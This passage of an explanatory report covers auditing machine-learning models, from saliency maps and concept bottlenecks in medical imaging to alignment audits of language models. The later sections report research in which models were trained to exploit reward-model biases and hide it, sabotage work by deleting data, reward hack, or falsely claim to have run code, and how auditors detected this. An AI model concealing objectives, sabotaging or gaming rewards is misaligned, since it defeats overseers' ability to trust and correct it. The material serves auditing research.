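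The second result is a serious problem because an auditor could easily conclude that the sound network was flawed. The third is harder to interpret. A low score means that the flawed network's maps looked different, but an auditor normally has no sound copy to compare them with. The maps also did not reliably reveal when a network relied on the blur, even to researchers who knew to look for it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

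| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The saliency maps had some effect, since people without a warning rated the flawed network 3, one point lower than the sound one. But 3 is a neutral rating, which would not stop a hospital from using a flawed model. People clearly rejected the flawed network only when they both knew about possible shortcuts and saw results for named concepts, such as the stripes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

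Newer results mostly support the pessimists. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first network's training data, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. The first network used the watermark, since its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the mark became equally common on both animals. Yet all five mapping methods highlighted the watermark for all three networks. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, while the network's training explained at most 3%.

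This casts some doubt on whether the network in the pneumonia study relied on the metal token, because a bright piece of metal might stand out on a map even if the network ignored it. DeGrave and colleagues dealt with this problem by using maps to find possible cues, then testing them with edits.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can at least warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong. They compared 303,768 decisions by each of two networks with reference labels. On a set of Stanford images, the brightest point of the DenseNet's map fell inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. At every hospital, the results ruled out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011.

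The DenseNet was wrong in 56.6% of the cases it flagged in Hanoi. Keeping only the half it was most confident about reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by map slightly raised the error rate. Measuring how chest-centred a map is can't catch a mistake caused by something inside the chest, such as a drain. The study also didn't test how radiologists would use the maps.

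Looking at many images together may work better. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises saliency maps across a dataset and reports finding shortcuts that had little effect on accuracy. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks the concepts a model used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and similar devices. Neither approach helps much with cues that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

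### Building named concepts into the network

People did best in the 2022 study when the explanation used named concepts. A concept bottleneck model makes such names part of the network, in four steps:

1. Experts choose a list of concepts, such as "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint" for knee X-rays.
2. People label the training images for each concept as well as for the diagnosis.
3. An image network learns to give each concept a score.
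4. A second, usually simple, model predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone.

Suppose the second model computes the log-odds of arthritis as −3 + 2 × spurs + 3 × narrowing. If an image scores 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, the log-odds are −0.6, which is a probability of 35%. A radiologist who sees that the joint is clearly narrowed can change the narrowing score to 1, which raises the probability to 86%. A radiologist can't correct an ordinary network this way, because it has no narrowing score to change.

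How much accuracy these networks lose depends on how well the concepts cover the task. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the name, reports a typical error of 0.42 in grading knee X-rays, against 0.44 for an unconstrained network. In identifying bird species, the concept model's error rate was about 20%, against 17.5% for the unconstrained network. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports concept models that beat the unconstrained network, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that accuracy can fall substantially when the final step may use only the concepts. Some designs avoid this by also giving the final step other information from the image, but then an auditor who reads the concept scores doesn't see everything that affects the diagnosis.

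### When concept scores carry hidden information

Even without a bypass, a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which is called leakage. Suppose one concept is "left knee", which is irrelevant to arthritis. A network might give left knees a score of 0.98 if the patient has arthritis and 0.96 if not, and give right knees 0.04 and 0.02. Every score identifies the correct knee, but the second decimal place reveals the diagnosis.

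*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a measure that would expose this:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the network's score for it, and y is the diagnosis. I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. If half the patients have arthritis, H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing which knee it is doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so I(c; y) is 0. The network's score determines the diagnosis completely, so I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit and the leakage is 1, the maximum. We can use a similar formula to check whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

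A model can have low leakage because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for the worst of four designs and 0.002 for the best. The best one predicts the label from the image, so its prediction doesn't depend on information hidden in the concepts. An auditor should find out what the final step uses before relying on this measure.

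Leakage also undermines corrections. In the knee example, a doctor who changes 0.98 to 1 makes the concept more accurate but erases the clue that the second model was using. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that human corrections can lower accuracy for this reason. It measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible result from the true concepts. High accuracy in a concept model can therefore be a warning sign. For example, if the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, the extra eight points came from information other than those concepts.

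One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round every score to yes or no before the final step. This would remove the clue in the second decimal place, but also the network's uncertainty about each concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead limits how much information the scores can carry during training, and reports less leakage even when many concepts are missing from the list.

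The image network inside a concept model can still take shortcuts, for example by predicting "fluid in the lungs" from a hospital's metal token, so the auditor has to repeat the outside tests and image edits for each concept. But radiologists can label each concept independently, which gives the auditor a standard to test against.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with examples from training. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, describe the best-known design, ProtoPNet. The network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to each learned prototype, which people can view as an image patch. It then keeps the best match for each prototype and scores each diagnosis with a weighted sum of these similarities.

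An auditor can look at all the prototypes and check whether they show disease. If one shows a metal token, the auditor can remove it from the calculation by setting its weight to zero. This gives the auditor a chance to notice a shortcut without suspecting it in advance, if the shortcut is visible. But the prototypes have no labels saying which feature they represent. A patch that contains both cloudy lung and part of a drain could match new images because of either, so the auditor has to edit one out and see whether the similarity falls.

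Karolczak and Stefanowski adapted the idea to patient records. Their network first learns to divide each measurement into ranges. For example, if two neighbouring blood glucose ranges have centres at 90 and 130, the cut-off is halfway between them, at 110. The network then selects small groups of measurements and compares them with groups from real patients. Karolczak and Stefanowski report accuracy competitive with common models. But for records, an additive model is usually easier to audit because it involves no hidden comparison.

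### Rewarding agreement with experts

Developers can also encourage a network to agree with expert knowledge without fixing its concepts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) took this approach to genomics in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*. Their program, BioNAS, tries many network designs and rewards those that predict well and agree with existing biological knowledge, such as the DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. In simplified form, the reward is

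reward = accuracy − λ × disagreement

where λ sets how much agreement matters. Take three invented networks:

| Network | Accuracy | Disagreement | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.920 | 0.870 | 0.670 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.815 |

As λ rises from 0 to 0.5, the selected network changes from A to B to C, and accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.84. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by only two points and removes more than half of the disagreement. If the search always finds the highest reward, raising λ can never increase accuracy on the data used for the search, because the search would already have selected any network that was both more accurate and closer to expert knowledge. Accuracy on other data may still improve if the experts' knowledge steers the search away from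 a shortcut.

This reward can weaken a later audit. Once developers have selected a network for matching known DNA patterns, the match is no longer independent evidence that the network learned real biology. Developers could leave some known patterns out of the reward so that an auditor can test the network on them.

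## Auditing large language models

Large language models are near the learned-network end of the spectrum. Their developers also use rewards, but the rewarded qualities, such as helpfulness, are much vaguer than a match with a known DNA pattern. The models can also produce almost any text, so an auditor has to decide what would count as a fault before looking for one.

### What people still fix

People make many choices before a language model answers any questions. They select the training text and pick the architecture, usually a transformer, which is a network that can draw on all the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. For the later stages of training, they collect example answers and set up a reward. This reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The company that runs the model can also start every conversation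 with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions.

An auditor can list these choices, just as they can list the parts of the fall-risk score, but this list reveals much less about the finished model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn, but not what they learn.

Some developers also publish a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. This gives auditors a standard to test against, which they lacked for the stroke networks. If the document says the model should correct users' mistakes, an auditor can send the model 500 messages that contain mistakes and count how many it fails to correct.

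OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't determine what its models do. If DUO had raised the high-risk cut-off in its student-grant profile from 60 to 70, every student with a score in the sixties would have left the high-risk group at once, because the profile applied the rule directly. If OpenAI rewrites a sentence in the Model Spec, the weights of its existing models stay the same. The developers have to train the models to follow the new version, and the training may work only in situations similar to the training examples.

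The document is also written in prose, so somebody has to judge whether a reply is "honest", whereas the four radiotherapy rules fitted into a few lines of code that could label 400,000 requests in under a second. Auditors usually leave this judgement to other language models, which don't always agree. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used panels of three judges, whose agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

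### Methods for finding a hidden behaviour

In scripted questioning, the auditor writes a fixed list of prompts, runs the model several times on each one because its answers vary, and grades the replies against written criteria. Other auditors can easily repeat the test, but it covers only situations the auditor thought of.

Automated questioning covers more ground. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a widely used tool for it, and an audit with it has four steps:

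1. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction, such as "see whether the model hides a mistake from its manager".
2. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays every part except the target model's, including the user and any software that the target tries to operate.
3. The target responds, and the auditor adapts the scenario over many turns.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour, for example from 1 to 10.

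With 111 seed instructions and 14 leading models, Anthropic elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse.

Auditors can also test a model outside the usual chat format. They can write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or give it raw text to continue (text completion). Developers train models to limit what they reveal when replying as an assistant, so these formats sometimes elicit information that ordinary questions don't.

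An auditor who has the training data can search it by meaning. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its content, does the same for the auditor's query, and returns the closest documents, even if they share no keywords with the query.

The remaining methods use activations, the numbers that a model computes between its layers. These are hard to read because one number usually responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that rewrites them as a short list of features. For activations x, it computes

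features = TopK(W₁x + b₁)
reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the reconstruction is close to x.

Suppose x is two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0) for cooking, (0, 1) for law and (0.6, 0.8) for AI regulation. With b₁ and b₂ at zero, the three features score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If K is 1, the autoencoder keeps only AI regulation, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces x exactly. Someone who read the two numbers separately would think the text was about cooking and law. In a real audit, a person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, and the auditor then looks for features that don't fit the conversation.

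These features may not match what the model computes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested autoencoders on a small language model whose true units they knew. The autoencoder feature closest to each true unit had an average cosine similarity to it of only 0.465, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. For a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, the average was 0.709.

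Auditors can also train probes on activations, as Goyal and colleagues did to detect lies. A probe needs labelled examples of the fault it's meant to detect, so it's little help in finding faults that nobody has thought of. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds that a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

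### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether human auditors could find a flaw planted in a language model. The researchers had trained the model to exploit faults in reward models, whether or not this helped the user, and to hide that it was doing so.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how a language model was trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The model first learned about 52 such biases from synthetic documents, including a preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The researchers left five biases out of this stage to test whether the model had learned the general objective of exploiting biases or only particular habits.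 One of the 52 biases was a very low score for any answer that admits to flaws in training, so concealing those flaws also served the objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only query it did not. Querying can still reveal clues, however. When the researchers had the original model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it complete a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% did. At those rates, 100 samples from the first method would have about a 70% chance of including at least one clue, and 100 from the second would almost certainly include one.

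Both methods almost completely failed on the replication, which used the open model Llama 3.3 70B and more thorough training against disclosure. A sparse autoencoder did better. One of the 20 most active features responded wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But the researchers already knew the model's objective when they looked. In the original Llama model, this feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

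Training data is probably also less useful in real audits than it was in the game. The researchers planted the flaw with documents that described it, so a search could find an explanation in plain English. If a model instead learns to exploit its reward by trial and error, its training data may contain no such explanation.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested a language model agent on the same game. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many attempts. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to its success. If attempts succeeded independently, four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success, so pooling many should have done better than 42%. Either the agent tended to repeat the same mistakes across attempts, or the pooling step discarded correct findings.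 Anthropic notes that the agent often fixated on an early idea within a single attempt. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, which may have inflated both figures.

### AuditBench

Comparing auditing tools requires more than one flawed model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, some praise everything Anthropic's researchers show them, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

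Each behaviour was planted in four ways, making 56 models. Half the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 documents that described it. Within each half, some models then learned to conceal the behaviour by imitating evasive answers, while the others were trained with a tougher method that also penalised revealing answers.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

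| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. It made a large difference because the auditor used the tools poorly by itself. The auditor never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. The "honesty" tool did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

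How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. With text completion and a helper, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% of those with the tougher training. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. A likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will reproduce similar text when it continues a document. On models with demonstrations and the tougher concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

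Access to activations helped only with the group that was easiest to audit, the document-trained models with weaker concealment training. Five tools that use activations raised the average success rate for this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger concealment training, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor little overall but were useful in particular cases. In one model trained to be sceptical of AI legislation, they revealed features about regulation, and the auditor found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 without them. They also revealed relevant features in models that cheat on programming tests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have investigated those features.

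These results don't show how often an auditor would raise false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and there is no penalty for nine wrong guesses. An audit of a real model must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong with it.

### Human judgement and the auditor's context

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own checks. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two they hadn't trained this way. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

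The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen by coin toss once in 32 tries. The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its transcripts of the other two contained clear evidence, including stated plans for sabotage. A few extreme scores barely change an average. If 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest average 3, the overall average is still below 3.07. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so an auditor should look at extreme cases as well as averages.

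This was still an easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. The two healthy models also show the limits of behaviour documents. One had extra training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, but it still misbehaved more often in the audit than Anthropic's production model. It started from an internal version that also misbehaved more than the production model, so the extra training may have helped without fully correcting the problem.

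A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases to work from. A measure of how closely its transcripts resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete a task, didn't change significantly.

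In October 2026, Slater and colleagues found that such material can change the result a great deal. They ran Petri on four pairs of auditor and target models, with 20 audits for nearly every combination. Without extra material, two pairs averaged 4.8 and 3.9 out of 10 for reward hacking. Giving the auditor an outside codebase lowered these scores to 1.3 and 1.8. The other two pairs were already at the bottom of the scale. Scores also fell in three of the four pairs when the team repeated the test with the material Kissane and colleagues had used, so the two studies conflict.

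By contrast, giving the auditor records of the target's earlier attempts at a similar test raised scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase came from a short summary of the test that the team supplied with the records. The summary probably gave the auditor better ideas for tempting the target to cheat. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on flattery or on compliance with harmful requests.

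A score of 1.7 or 6.1 therefore depends on the auditor model and its instructions as well as the target, much as the sepsis model's AUROC depended on how researchers counted patients. People running an audit should publish everything they gave the auditor model, and compare two targets only under identical conditions. Even then, a low score may just mean that the auditor model didn't try the right situation.

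### Testing how quickly a model learns a behaviour

An auditor who suspects a behaviour but can't guess what triggers it can try training the model to show that behaviour. If the behaviour is already there, training only has to make it more general, which should require smaller changes to the weights than creating it from nothing. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test this idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

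They train the model briefly on obvious examples of the behaviour, but allow only a small random share of the adjustable weights to change. They then repeat the training with all of those weights free and calculate

R = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

For example, scores of 3.2 and 5 give an R of 0.64. The auditor compares R with the result for a similar model that shouldn't have the behaviour, or for an unrelated behaviour in the same model.

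The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the weights free, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in the model. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an untrained version of the same model, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviours. However, the researchers had chosen these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly.

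The method still requires the auditor to suspect roughly the right behaviour and to choose a suitable share of weights. No model learns anything if the share is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Building structure into language models

Researchers have also tried to make the models themselves easier to audit. The most hand-built approach is Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might count the opening brackets before each token, and the compiled weights would do the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) observe in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that such a network is readable because of how people compiled it, not because of anything it learned. Researchers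 can use it to test auditing tools because they already know how it works, but nobody can write a program that covers everything a chatbot does.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead let small models learn from Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its answers. The part that remains is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

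One circuit uses 12 units and 9 connections to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, but two among 80 give 0.025, which is less than the 0.125 from a single bracket among 8. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and then confirmed that it did, which is the kind of evidence an auditor needs. Ordinary models of similar ability made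 the same mistake.

But each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the account of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 smaller components. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

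A model can have a small circuit for a chosen task without being readable as a whole. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights by setting each one to zero and seeing which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, the rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text. Among non-zero weights, 15.0% passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in the second model's non-sparse counterpart. Sparsity helped, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

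Korznikov and colleagues limited activity instead of weights. Each layer of their five-layer model has 8,192 units, but only the eight most active can contribute for any token. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 units were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat" as the next word. Of 15 more sentences, 14 needed no more than 50 units to reach that level, with a median of 12. Switching off the 11 units for "eat" still left a fifth of the original probability, so other units can partly replace them. An auditor who removed a dangerous circuit would need to check for such backups. Another limitation is that the model learned only from simple children's stories.

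Other designs divide a model into specialised modules or separate its representations by meaning. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) review these designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and find that they tend to make models less capable or harder to train. Dividing a model into modules doesn't necessarily make it readable, because the units inside each module can still respond to many unrelated concepts.

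Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs released in 2026, is the largest of these readable designs, with 8 billion parameters. It applies a concept bottleneck to text. The developers used software to label more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to pass its predictions through a layer that adds up the concepts' contributions. For example, the word "eat" scores exactly 2.6 if the concept "food" adds 1.5, "hunger" adds 0.7 and an unlabelled remainder adds 0.4. A user can weaken a concept and see how the text changes.

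Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the penalty for the added structure stayed roughly constant as the models grew. This penalty is much smaller than that of sparse weights, but the structure also explains less. The concept layer has only 4% of the parameters, and most of the rest belong to a transformer that computes which concepts apply, a step auditors still can't read. The unlabelled remainder could also carry a hidden behaviour, so an auditor should measure how much it contributes, especially where a fault would do the most harm.
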